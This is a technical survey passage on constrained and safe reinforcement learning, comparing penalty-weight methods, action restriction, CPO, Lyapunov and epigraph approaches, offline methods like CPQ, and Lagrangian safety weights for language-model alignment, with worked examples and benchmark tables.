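The probability of reaching an unsafe state is 1 if the current state is unsafe. Otherwise, it is the average of this probability over the possible next states. The maximum causes no error because its first term is either 0 or 1, and a probability is never above 1.

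They also object that the worst violation can give an agent that is already unsafe no incentive to recover. Suppose a robot has a violation of 1 and can either stay there for ever or return to safety on the next step. The worst violation is 1 in both cases, and so is the discounted version that Yu and colleagues use for training, so the safety value does not favour returning. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted total of violations is 100 for staying and 1 for returning, so using the total strongly favours returning.

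Their method, RESPO, accordingly uses a total cost in infeasible states. In its deterministic form, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[(1-\varphi^*(s))\,V_r^\pi(s)-\varphi^*(s)\,V_c^\pi(s)\big]$$

with the constraint that $V_c^\pi(s)=0$ in every feasible starting state. Here $\varphi^*$ is the violation probability under a safest policy, so it is 0 in feasible states and 1 elsewhere. The agent maximises reward where it can be safe and minimises total harm where it cannot. Ganai and colleagues prove that, with a discount factor close enough to 1, the optimal policy returns to the feasible set whenever some policy can.

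When the dynamics are random, $\varphi^*$ can take values between 0 and 1, and it shifts the emphasis gradually from reward to safety. A state where even the safest policy has a 30% chance of a violation is neither simply feasible nor infeasible. The researchers prove convergence to a locally optimal policy. In three families of simulated robot tasks, they report better rewards and safety than existing methods, with few or no violations.

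With a separate weight for every state, the agent must also estimate how dangerous each state would be under a policy it is not following. If it underestimates that danger, it pursues reward where it should be limiting harm.

### Raising one weight moves the others

All these methods use one network to set a weight for every state, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that this makes training much less stable. Even a single weight lags behind the policy and overshoots. With a network, an overshoot at one state also spreads to others.

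The mechanism is simple. If the violation at state $x$ is $F(x)$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the network's parameters $w$ changes the weight at another state $y$ by about

$$\Delta\lambda(y)\approx\eta\,F(x)\;\nabla_w\lambda(x)\cdot\nabla_w\lambda(y)$$

If each state had its own weight in a table, the gradients of the weights at any two different states would have an inner product of zero. In a network, the weights share parameters, so the inner product is usually not zero. A simple example is $\lambda(x)=a+bx$, with a hazard at $x=1$, where the violation is 1, and another state at $x=0$, which is exactly on the limit. One gradient step with step size $\eta$ adds $\eta$ to both $a$ and $b$. This raises the weight at the hazard by $2\eta$ and the weight at the other state by $\eta$, even though the violation there is zero.

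Zhang and colleagues describe two consequences. First, the network can penalise safe states near a hazard too heavily, which makes the agent avoid them. Second, once the agent has learned to avoid the hazard, most new data come from safe states. Updates on those states also lower the weight at the hazard, so the agent may return to it.

They propose two remedies. One is to train the network by regression. At each update the algorithm works out the weight that each sampled state should have,

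$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\{\lambda(x)+\rho F(x),\,0\}$$

where $\rho$ is the strength of the method's quadratic penalty, and then fits the network to these targets. In the two-state example, the target rises by $\rho$ at the hazard and stays the same at $x=0$. A complete fit adds $\rho$ to $b$ and leaves $a$ alone, so only the hazard's weight changes.

The benefit comes from fitting the same targets over several steps. The first regression step points in the same direction as ordinary gradient ascent, apart from the rule that no target can be negative. Only the later steps can undo the accidental change at the neighbour. The published algorithm takes five steps per update, but its formula defines the target in terms of the current network. Recalculating the targets before each step would reduce the method to gradient ascent in most states, so a reproduction needs to hold them fixed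 during each update.

The other remedy is the quadratic penalty itself, which discourages violations before the network has adjusted the weights. When the root-mean-square violation exceeds $1/\rho$, the algorithm raises $\rho$ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5. States under the limit also contribute to this measure, but only up to $\lambda/\rho$. The penalty is zero at a binding constraint, so it can stabilise training without changing the solution if the weights are correct.

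By the supporting theorems, the weights converge to an optimal set and any limit of the policies is globally optimal. The theorems require deterministic dynamics, a network that fits its targets exactly, and a policy that is fully optimised before each change of the weights. They also require the expected reward to be concave in the policy and the violation to be convex, which is rarely true when one action affects the value of another. Suppose the reward is the product of two successive actions, each between 0 and 1. Choosing 0 twice earns 0 and choosing 1 twice earns 1, so concavity requires choosing 0.5 twice to earn at least 0.5, but it earns 0.25. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual way to restore convexity, by working with visit frequencies, is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints.

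The theorem also proves only weak convergence of the weights, which means that averages of $\lambda$ over any fixed region converge. The weight at a particular state could in principle keep changing, and a designer who wants to use the network as a danger map would need that weight to converge too.

### Evidence for the steadier network

Zhang and colleagues tested the combined method on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five training runs of four million steps each. The tasks included reaching goals, pressing buttons, circling within boundaries and running under a speed limit. They updated the multiplier network once every 200 policy updates, with a learning rate one tenth that of the other networks.

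The budget on the discounted number of violations was 0.1, because a budget of zero made the policies too cautious. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation that is certain to happen 230 steps ahead counts as 0.099, so the budget permits it. States closer to that violation exceed the budget, so preventing it depends on the weights of those states.

Four of the comparison methods used the same learning algorithm, which makes this comparison a better test of the weights than the original evaluation of Feasible Actor-Critic. The four methods were a single weight, a PID-controlled weight, a single weight with a quadratic penalty, and a multiplier network trained by gradient ascent as in Feasible Actor-Critic. The single weight and the gradient-ascent network both oscillated strongly. PID control and the quadratic penalty reduced the oscillations but often lowered returns. The new method had the best overall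 combination of return and cost over the last 10% of training, and its results varied less between tasks.

That overall comparison rescales the scores on each task so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. A method can therefore rank first on cost without meeting the limit. A separate comparison tested the effect of the regression by keeping the quadratic penalty but going back to gradient ascent. Training then oscillated more, and both return and safety were worse.

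Maps of the weights give some idea of what the network learned. In a navigation task, the weights around each obstacle rose with the robot's speed, as they should, because a faster robot takes longer to brake. The weights inside the obstacles fell with speed, because a faster robot leaves sooner. At high speed, the older network gave almost the whole map a high weight. In the circling task, the new network's weights were symmetric for a stationary robot and shifted to the right when it moved right. Zhang and colleagues judged these maps by eye, without the comparison to an exact feasible set that Yu and colleagues had made for the double integrator.

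## Enforcing the constraint without a penalty weight

Even when each state has its own weight, a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Route C earns 6 and incurs one unit of constraint cost, so at a weight of 10 it scores $6-10=-4$ and the delivery car stays parked. If a customer adds a bonus of 5, route C scores $11-10=1$ and the car sets off, although nobody has decided that the risk is now acceptable.

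Defenders of penalties usually argue that a finite one is enough when rewards are bounded, but the designer seldom knows how large it must be, or what $\lambda^*$ is for a positive budget. Tuning can find the weight during training, but the agent learns with the wrong one until then. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that a Lagrangian policy is safe only in the limit, with little guarantee for the policies the agent follows during training.

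The alternative is to make the constraint a condition on the agent's choice instead of a term in its score.

### Removing actions before maximising

The most direct method is to delete the unsafe actions and maximise reward over the rest. Constrained Q-learning does this inside the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s')}Q(s',a')$$

Here $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s')$ is the set of permitted actions in $s'$. If these sets are fixed and never empty, the problem is an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, and the earlier contraction argument applies. The restriction has to hold during learning as well as when the agent acts, because otherwise the agent overvalues actions that lead to rewards it will not be allowed to take, such as the prize in the earlier example.

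The designer must replace the weight with a model that identifies unsafe actions, including those that do no immediate harm. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and is 12 metres from a wall. It can brake at up to 10 m/s² and chooses an action every tenth of a second. If it holds its speed for one step, it will have 10.5 metres left but need 11.25 to stop. It must therefore brake at almost 5 m/s² or harder straight away, and the model has to rule out every gentler action, whatever its reward. Theile and colleagues define a feasibility model that accepts an action only if no possible result breaks a constraint and some policy can avoid violations from then on.

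An agent with only a few possible actions can skip the rejected ones, but it can't check every value of an acceleration or a steering angle, because there are infinitely many. Some methods replace an unsafe action with a preset safe one, draw new actions until one passes, or move the action to the nearest safe one. In action mapping, Theile and colleagues instead train a network, before the task begins, to turn a state and an arbitrary code into a safe action, with its outputs spread evenly over all the safe actions. A second network then learns which code earns the most reward in each state. If the first network is perfect, every code gives a safe action, so the second network can be trained without the constraint.

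They tested this on a robot arm among obstacles, with an exact feasibility model, and on path planning for a vehicle at constant speed, with an approximate one. They report better results than Lagrangian and projection methods, especially with the approximate model. They do not promise safety, because a trained generator can still produce unsafe actions. Its training must balance that error against missing some safe actions, a trade-off much like the one a penalty weight controls.

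A trade-off between reward and risk is harder to avoid when no action is completely safe. If every action carries some risk of a skid, no action is permitted until the designer chooses an acceptable level of risk. An action just below that level then incurs no penalty and one just above it is forbidden, however much their rewards differ.

### Limiting each policy update

A budget on total cost rarely divides actions into safe and unsafe ones in advance, because whether the agent can afford an action depends on what it does later. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method from 2017, applies the budget to changes in the policy. At each update it predicts how a small change $\Delta$ in the network's parameters will affect reward and cost. If $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $e$ is the present excess over the budget, the update solves

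$$\max_\Delta\ g\cdot\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad e+b\cdot\Delta\le 0,\quad \|\Delta\|\le\delta$$

The limit $\delta$ keeps the change small enough for the prediction to hold. CPO measures the change by its effect on the action probabilities, but its ordinary length is enough to illustrate the method.

When both limits bind, the best step points in the direction $g-\lambda b$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the predicted cost. A Lagrangian method with the same weight would move in the same direction, but CPO calculates a new $\lambda$ for every update. Suppose $g=(3,1)$, $b=(2,0)$ and $\delta=1$. If the policy is exactly at the budget, the best step is $(0,1)$ and $\lambda=1.5$. If it is one unit over, the best step is about $(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $\lambda$ rises to 1.79. If it is three units over, no permitted step meets the budget, and the algorithm has to ignore reward until the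 cost comes down.

CPO needs accurate gradients and predictions that hold over the whole step. Chow and colleagues say that its policies are safe during training but that its convergence is hard to analyse. The predictions can fail in practice, as in the navigation tests by Ma and colleagues, where CPO had the highest share of unsafe actions.

Chow and colleagues take their own guarantee from Lyapunov functions, which control theorists use to prove that a system settles down. In their method, the function $L(s)$ acts as an allowance for all the cost from state $s$ onwards. It is at most $d$ at the start and zero at the end of the episode. In every state, the policy must satisfy

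$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,L(s')\Big]\le L(s)$$

The expected cost of the current step plus the expected allowance at the next state must not exceed the current allowance. A policy that satisfies this rule in every state meets the budget, because its expected total cost cannot exceed the starting allowance.

To build $L$, the designer needs a policy that already meets the budget. Suppose a trip has two steps, the budget is 3, and a known policy costs 1 per step. Spreading the spare unit evenly gives an allowance of 3 before the first step and 1.5 before the second, so each step may cost up to 1.5. If the best policy costs 2 on the first step and 1 on the second, this rule excludes it, even though its total cost is exactly 3. Allowances of 3 and then 1 would permit it. Chow and colleagues prove that their allowance permits an optimal policy if the known policy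 is close enough to the optimal one, but a designer can seldom check whether it is.

The best action probabilities in each state are the solution of a small linear program, and the multiplier on its constraint again acts as a penalty weight. If the limit on expected constraint cost is 1.5, and the agent can choose an action with cost 1 or a more rewarding one with cost 2, the solution is to choose each half the time. The weight alone would give the two actions equal penalised values, without determining how often to choose each.

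### Adding the cost so far to the state

An agent that knows its cost so far can apply the budget to a whole trip. As the shortcut example showed, a penalty on the amount by which a trip's total cost exceeds the budget has no Bellman equation unless the state includes the cost so far. Jiang, Mai and colleagues add this running total to the state in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*. The penalty is zero while the total stays within a limit $c_{\max}$. On the step that exceeds the limit, the penalty is $\lambda$ times the whole total, and on each later step it is $\lambda$ times the new cost. Each penalty depends only on the enlarged state and the time, so the Bellman equation holds again.

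This method still uses a weight $\lambda$, but it penalises only trips whose cost exceeds the limit. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the limit is 4. One route has a cost of 3 and a reward of 3, and two others each have a cost of 5 and a reward of 8. An ordinary Lagrangian penalises the safe route too, so it prefers that route only when $\lambda$ exceeds $(8-3)/(5-3)=2.5$. If only the unsafe routes are penalised, their value, $8-5\lambda$, falls below 3 as soon as $\lambda$ exceeds 1. When Jiang and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from zero, they first found a safe policy at 2.6 with the ordinary Lagrangian and at 1.1 with the restricted penalty.

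They also prove that every $\lambda$ above a certain bound gives a policy that meets a limit on expected cost. That policy may be far from the best one. In the example, taking a high-cost route half the time has an expected cost of exactly 4 and earns a reward of 5.5, but with a weight above 1 the penalised agent always takes the low-cost route and earns 3. The bound is also infinite if some policy always has a cost of exactly $c_{\max}$, because its formula divides by the smallest amount of the limit left unused, which is then zero. In training, Jiang and colleagues multiply $\lambda$ by 0.95 whenever recent trips have all stayed within the limit, so they still tune the weight.

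The same device helps with a joint chance constraint, which sets a minimum probability $\alpha$ that a whole trip is safe. The standard approach minimises the expected task cost, such as energy use, over all trips, including those that fail. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) show that this encourages failures with a low task cost. They simulated a delivery robot that needed at least a 0.6 probability of reaching a target among obstacles within 15 steps, while using as little driving effort as possible. Under the standard approach, the robot often stayed near its starting point, using almost no effort, and took a long, careful route on the other trips.

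The alternative counts only the task cost of successful trips. The state includes the task cost so far, and an extra decision at the end determines whether the trip counts. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, a trip counts if it succeeded and had a task cost below $\lambda$. The paper gives this cut-off as $\lambda(1-\alpha)$, which does not match the objective it later solves. The table gives average task costs on four maps.

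| Map | Standard: successful trips, failed trips | Only successes count: successful trips, failed trips |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38, 0.96 | 16.23, 6.85 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23, 0.68 | 14.31, 6.75 |
| Zigzag | 13.30, 0.72 | 12.63, 6.83 |
| Balls | 9.21, 0.73 | 7.04, 4.10 |

The cost of successful trips fell on every map, by between 1% and 24%. The cost of failed trips rose because the robot now failed while trying to reach the target. This approach suits tasks where failure is final, such as flying an aircraft, where fuel use no longer matters after a crash. It would be a poor choice for controlling a building's temperature, because energy use still matters after the building has briefly been too warm.

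The designer specifies the probability $\alpha$, and a search finds the matching penalty weight $\lambda$. On a map with a risky short cut, the share of successful trips was 47% at $\lambda=16$, 64% at 18 and 96% at 20. Because small changes in $\lambda$ can change the success rate this much, the search may have to mix two policies at random to reach a particular $\alpha$. The main drawback is the larger state space. Dividing the task cost into 225 levels turned a grid of 2,500 positions into more than 560,000 states.

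### Searching over the task cost

The epigraph form replaces the multiplier with a search over the task cost itself. Let $J(\pi)$ be the task cost of a policy, which is the negative of its reward, and let $h(\pi)$ be its worst violation, which is zero or less for a safe policy. For a target $z$, the inner problem is

$$\min_\pi\ \max\{h(\pi),\ J(\pi)-z\}$$

If the result is zero or less, some safe policy has a task cost of at most $z$. The outer problem is to find the smallest such $z$, which is the constrained optimum. Suppose a fast policy has a task cost of 4 and a violation of 1, and a slow one has a task cost of 7 and a violation of −1.

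| Target $z$ | Score of fast policy | Score of slow policy | Inner choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | fast, not acceptable |
| 6.5 | 1 | 0.5 | slow, not acceptable |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | slow, acceptable |

The search stops at 7 and returns the slow policy. No bonus for the fast policy, even of a million, would change this, because that policy's score cannot fall below its violation of 1.

The inner problem has a Bellman equation once $z$ is part of the state. If the present step has a task cost of $l$, the target for the rest of the trip is $z'=z-l$, and

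$$V(s,z)=\max\{h(s),\,V(s',z')\}$$

This method requires deterministic dynamics, as does the earlier recursion for the worst violation. One network can learn a policy for every target $z$, and a robot can then find the smallest acceptable $z$ with a one-dimensional search while it operates.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) extend the method to teams of robots in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*. In their algorithm, Def-MARL, each robot finds the smallest target $z$ at which its own predicted violation is acceptable. In theory the robots should then share their targets and all adopt the largest, but skipping this step made little difference in the paper's tests. Zhang, So and colleagues expect steadier training than with a Lagrangian at a zero budget, where the multiplier can only rise and the policy gradient grows with it. Def-MARL subtracts $z$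 from the task cost, so a larger $z$ does not enlarge the gradient.

A trade-off between safety and task cost still appears in two places. When the target is too low, the maximum is taken over a violation and a cost overrun, so the units of $h$ affect which policy solves the inner problem. This can affect training, but it does not change the final answer if the values are exact. Def-MARL also needs a safety margin because its learned values contain errors, and the designer sets this margin to decide how much task cost to accept for extra safety. When three robots had to spread out along a line, raising the margin from 0 to its maximum of 0.5 increased the share of safe robots from 93.4% to 100% and the task cost from 0.102 to 0.127.

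### Penalised and constrained methods compared

In the first large comparison, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced the Safety Gym tasks and found that Lagrangian versions of standard algorithms generally kept costs near the limit, while approximation errors led CPO to exceed it. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) report that CPO's average cost also exceeded the limit, set at 25, on six of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They acknowledge that CPO may have needed more training than the comparison allowed.

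Def-MARL, which uses the epigraph method, did better than penalties in tests by Zhang and colleagues. In six tasks, three simulated robots had to reach goals or take up positions without colliding. In two others, several agents jointly controlled running half-cheetahs behind a moving wall. The researchers trained each method three times and tested it from 32 starting positions. In the six robot tasks, between 97.9% and 99.0% of the robots trained with Def-MARL stayed safe for the whole run. The baselines included fixed penalties with coefficients of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, and Lagrangian methods with starting weights of 1 and 5. The lowest weights generally gave low task costs but frequent violations, while the highest gave similar safety to Def-MARL at much higher task costs.

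This comparison was not a fair test of a well-chosen weight. The two Lagrangian baselines had a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, so their weights barely moved, and Def-MARL was in effect compared with five fixed weights that were the same for every task. With a coefficient of 0.02, the penalty for an unsafe step can be as small as 0.01, about the same as the team's penalty for one step at a distance of 1 from its goals, so frequent violations are unsurprising. A sweep of weights for each task, like the one by Spoor and colleagues, might have found a better compromise. Most of Def-MARL's settings were kept constant, but the researchers set its range of targets separately for different tasks.

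Two further tests support the claim about instability. In the first, a Lagrangian baseline with a much higher learning rate did adjust its penalty weight, but its training was erratic. In the second, run on one task, the Lagrangian method used the same worst-violation measure as Def-MARL, with three different learning rates. The lowest rate gave an unsafe policy, and the other two gave unstable training and a much higher task cost.

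Liu and colleagues keep the learned weight on cost and add a Safety-Guiding Policy Constraint (SGPC). During training, if the predicted cost of the policy's action exceeds the limit, the algorithm tries 15 or 63 small random changes to the action and looks for one that reduces the excess by enough to justify the change. The update then pulls the policy towards the safer action, with a strength set by a second learned weight, $\mu$. This weight can rise but never fall, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy drifts back over the limit. The method therefore still relies on penalty weights, and SGPC does not alter the actions that the robot carries out.

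The table shows average return and cost on five of the eight tasks, with a cost limit of 25. Every column except CPO uses soft actor-critic as its underlying algorithm. Each average covers five training runs and 500 test episodes.

| Task | Single weight | PID weight | CPO | SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,331, 22.1 | 1,618, 27.9 | 2,369, 35.2 | 2,886, 7.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,322, 195.3 | 2,521, 3.0 | 1,802, 30.4 | 2,658, 0.0 |
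| Walker | 921, 27.1 | 1,608, 17.1 | 1,520, 44.9 | 2,831, 1.5 |
| Point robot, goal | 20.6, 21.3 | 26.2, 26.5 | 7.1, 19.4 | 25.6, 12.6 |
| Point robot, buttons | 32.6, 26.9 | 33.2, 22.0 | 12.0, 31.1 | 29.4, 14.4 |

SGPC's average cost was below the limit on all eight tasks, while the average cost with a single weight exceeded it on four. Liu and colleagues do not report how many episodes broke the limit. In the point robot's goal task, some SGPC episodes must have broken it, because their costs averaged 12.6 with a standard deviation of 16.7. If every episode's cost had stayed between 0 and the limit of 25, the standard deviation could not have exceeded 12.5.

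The penalised baselines ran with the default settings of a public code library, without tuning for each task. Liu and colleagues chose SGPC's own settings after comparing alternatives, and used different ones for running and navigation. They kept the other training settings the same as in the single-weight version. Removing the guidance on the ant and walker tasks brought back low returns and higher costs, so the guidance helped at those settings, but a better-tuned weight might have narrowed the gap.

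SGPC also leaves much of the budget unused, probably because its extra constraint is stricter than the stated one. The extra constraint discourages a high predicted cost in any state where the search finds a better action, whereas the budget limits only the average cost. A fairer comparison would give the baselines a lower limit, which the experiments roughly allow. With a limit of 15, the PID method earned 2,829 on the ant task at a cost of 5.4, almost the same as SGPC with a limit of 25. On the walker, it earned only 968, far less than SGPC, at a cost of 12.9. A tighter limit cannot raise the best achievable return, so the PID method's improvement on the ant under the lower limit, from 1,618 to 2,829, must come from differences in how well the runs trained.

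## When the cost is learned from data: offline control and language models

Penalised and constrained methods both need an estimate of how much harm an action will cause. In a simulator, the agent can correct a wrong estimate by trying the action. Hospitals and power plants can rarely allow that, so the controller's designers have to learn the cost from records of past decisions. For a chatbot, the cost is learned from people's judgements of sample responses. In both cases the agent maximises a score that contains estimation errors, so it tends to choose actions that the errors make look better than they are.

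### Why a larger weight does not help

Suppose ten actions have the same reward and a true cost value of 1. The errors in their estimated cost values are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. If an agent picks the action with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be 0.23 on average, but the action's true cost value will still be 1.

Raising the penalty weight can make this worse. Suppose the delivery car can also take route E, with a reward of 4 and a true cost of 5. No recorded trip used this route, and the learned model gives it a cost of zero.

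| Weight | Best-scoring route | Estimated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | C | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | E | 0 | 5 |

The estimated cost falls as the weight rises, as proved earlier, but the true cost goes back up to 5. Route E scores 4 at every weight because its estimated cost is zero.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that biased cost estimates also distort a learned weight. An algorithm that raises the weight until the estimated cost meets the budget will leave the true cost 2 above the budget if the estimates are 2 too low. If they are 2 too high, the agent gives up reward unnecessarily.

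A designer could instead plan for the worst case. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a policy against the least favourable objective in a set of plausible ones. They show that a constrained problem already has this form, with the multipliers as the uncertain part. The set could also include errors in the cost. But if the allowance for error is the same for every state and action, the worst case adds the same amount to every policy's discounted cost, which leaves the ranking of penalised scores unchanged. To change the agent's choice, the allowance has to be larger for actions that the data cover poorly.

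### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) introduced CPQ, an early method based on this idea. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset and no new trials. The obvious safety constraints, limiting the cost value and keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour, conflict if some of that behaviour was unsafe. Deleting the unsafe episodes removes the conflict but also discards highly rewarded decisions that a safe policy could have reused.

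CPQ has three parts:

1. It raises the learned cost value of unfamiliar actions above the limit $d$. A separate network, trained on the recorded actions, flags an action as unfamiliar if it fits their pattern badly.
2. It learns the reward value while counting any unsafe next action as worth nothing:

$$Q_r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\mathbf 1[Q_c(s',a')\le d]\;Q_r(s',a')\big]$$

3. It trains the policy to maximise $\mathbf 1[Q_c(s,a)\le d]\,Q_r(s,a)$.

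The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Zero is a pessimistic value only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. If every step had a reward of −1, a value of zero would rank unsafe actions highest. If every action in a state exceeds the limit, they all get a value of zero, so the policy cannot use these values to pick the least harmful one.

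Despite its name, CPQ chooses actions using an indicator that checks whether the cost value is within the limit, rather than by subtracting a weighted cost. Xu and colleagues first tried maximising $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$ with the raised cost values, but it did not work well. Raising the cost values of unfamiliar actions also raises those of similar familiar actions, and a weighted penalty lowers their scores in proportion to that error. Suppose the limit is 30 and the error raises an action's cost value from 10 to 25. With a weight of 1, the error lowers the action's score by 15, but the indicator still accepts the action.

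### What the error bound covers

The theory compares the learned reward value with that of the best safe policy obtainable from the data. After many rounds of training, the difference is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}}+\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{g}}\right)\sqrt{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ limits the squared fitting error in each round. An action counts as familiar if its probability in the data is at least $\epsilon$ times its probability under the policy. The quantity $g$ is the lowest frequency, in the data, of any state that the policy visits.

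As printed, the bound tightens as $\epsilon$ falls, which would mean that accepting less familiar actions improves the guarantee. Xu and colleagues' proof in a workshop version of the paper has $1-\epsilon$ at the corresponding step, which reverses this effect. The bound is also very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first term in the brackets alone multiplies $\sqrt\delta$ by about 400,000, although values cannot exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

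A second part of the theorem guarantees that the policy's learned cost value is at most $d$. The true cost is within the limit only if the learned value is not too low. The supporting result on raising the costs of unfamiliar actions also assumes that those actions appear at least occasionally in the data, so it does not cover actions that never appear.

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots (a hopper, a half-cheetah and a walker) with limits on joint torque. Each dataset had two million samples, half from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe one with high reward. CPQ earned more reward than two existing offline methods with Lagrangian penalties, and it stayed within the limit. In one of those methods, the weight on cost and the weight on staying near the data rose in turn, until reward had little influence. CPQ sometimes stayed further below the limit than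 it needed to because it misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar. In the workshop version, a threshold at the 75th percentile of the unfamiliarity measure worked better than one at the 50th or the 99th.

Later offline methods use transformers and diffusion models, which learn to imitate whole stretches of recorded behaviour. Hu and colleagues train a transformer to predict the recorded action from the recent history and from target levels of reward and cost. The training loss also subtracts a weighted reward value and adds a weighted cost value. They divide each weight by the average size of the corresponding values, so a change of units has little effect. When the agent acts, it uses the same cost values to rule out actions above the limit, then takes the remaining action with the highest reward value. They report better results than strong earlier methods across 38 benchmark tasks,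 and the user can change the limit without retraining.

In their published formulas, Hu and colleagues learn two estimates of the cost value and use the lower one as the training target. This is a standard way to avoid overestimating reward, but applying it to costs works against safety because it makes harm look smaller. If both estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower one is 0.56 too low on average. Xu and colleagues did not take the lower estimate for costs, to avoid this underestimation.

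### A prompt, a response and a reference model

A language model fits the same framework if the state is a prompt $x$ and the action is a whole response $y$. There is then only one decision, so subtracting the cost from the reward beforehand or afterwards gives the same score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns scores that predict which one they prefer. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, but penalises moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

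Safe RLHF, a 2023 method by Dai and colleagues, adds a second model that scores harm. It maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on the average harm score, and adjusts one Lagrangian weight during training. For a fixed weight, the objective on one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical and positive otherwise.

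This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r-\lambda c=\beta\log(\pi_\lambda/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$$

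The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only if $\pi=\pi_\lambda$. So for any $\beta>0$, each weight has exactly one best policy, and the ties that caused problems in the crossing example cannot occur.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The harmful one has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the harmless one has a reward of 1 and no cost. With $\beta=1$, the probability of the harmful response is $1/(1+e^{\lambda-1})$.

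| Weight $\lambda$ | Probability of the harmful response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| 3.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 5.6 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

Without the KL term, the harmful response would disappear as soon as the weight passed 1. With the KL term, each further tenfold reduction in the response's probability requires about 2.3 more units of weight. A positive budget can be met exactly, for example with a weight of 3.2 for a budget of 0.1, but no finite weight meets a budget of zero because the probability never reaches zero.

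An error in the cost model changes these numbers substantially. If the model assigns the harmful response a cost of 0.5 instead of 1, the response's probability at a weight of 3.2 is 0.35. If the designer instead tunes the weight until the policy's estimated cost is 0.1, the probability is 0.2, twice the budget. If the model assigns the response a cost of zero, the probability stays at 0.73 whatever the weight.

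### One weight, calibrated before use

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, find the weight without retraining the language model. Their method, LARA, samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts and minimises the dual function

$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\Big(\frac{r-\lambda c}{\beta}\Big)\Big]+\lambda d$$

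As before, the expected cost of the optimal policy $\pi_\lambda$ never rises as the weight $\lambda$ increases, so bisection finds the weight at which this cost meets the budget.

They also bound the calibration error, but the constants in the bound grow exponentially with the size of the scores relative to $\beta$. For the two responses above, with a search range from 0 to 4, the guarantee would require about $10^{23}$ sampled responses per prompt. In practice, a few hundred would typically give a weight within about 0.1 of the correct value.

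The calibrated weight is then used in an existing method for choosing responses, mainly Best-of-N, which samples $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$. Chittepu and colleagues present the calibrated weight as the solution of the constrained problem for such methods, but it is exact only for $\pi_\lambda$, and Best-of-N follows a different policy. In the two-response example with $N=8$, Best-of-N returns the harmful response 99.6% of the time at any weight below 1 and 0.4% of the time at any weight above 1. Only a weight of exactly 1, where the two responses tie, could give the intended 10%.

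With many prompts and varied responses, the jump becomes a smoother curve. In tests with two language models of about three billion parameters, weights below the calibrated one broke the limit on the estimated cost, while weights above it met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. For the Llama model, the calibrated weight was 0.6. On 1,024 test prompts, scored by separate reward and cost models, Best-of-N with this weight had the best trade-off among the methods that leave the language model unchanged, but Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better.

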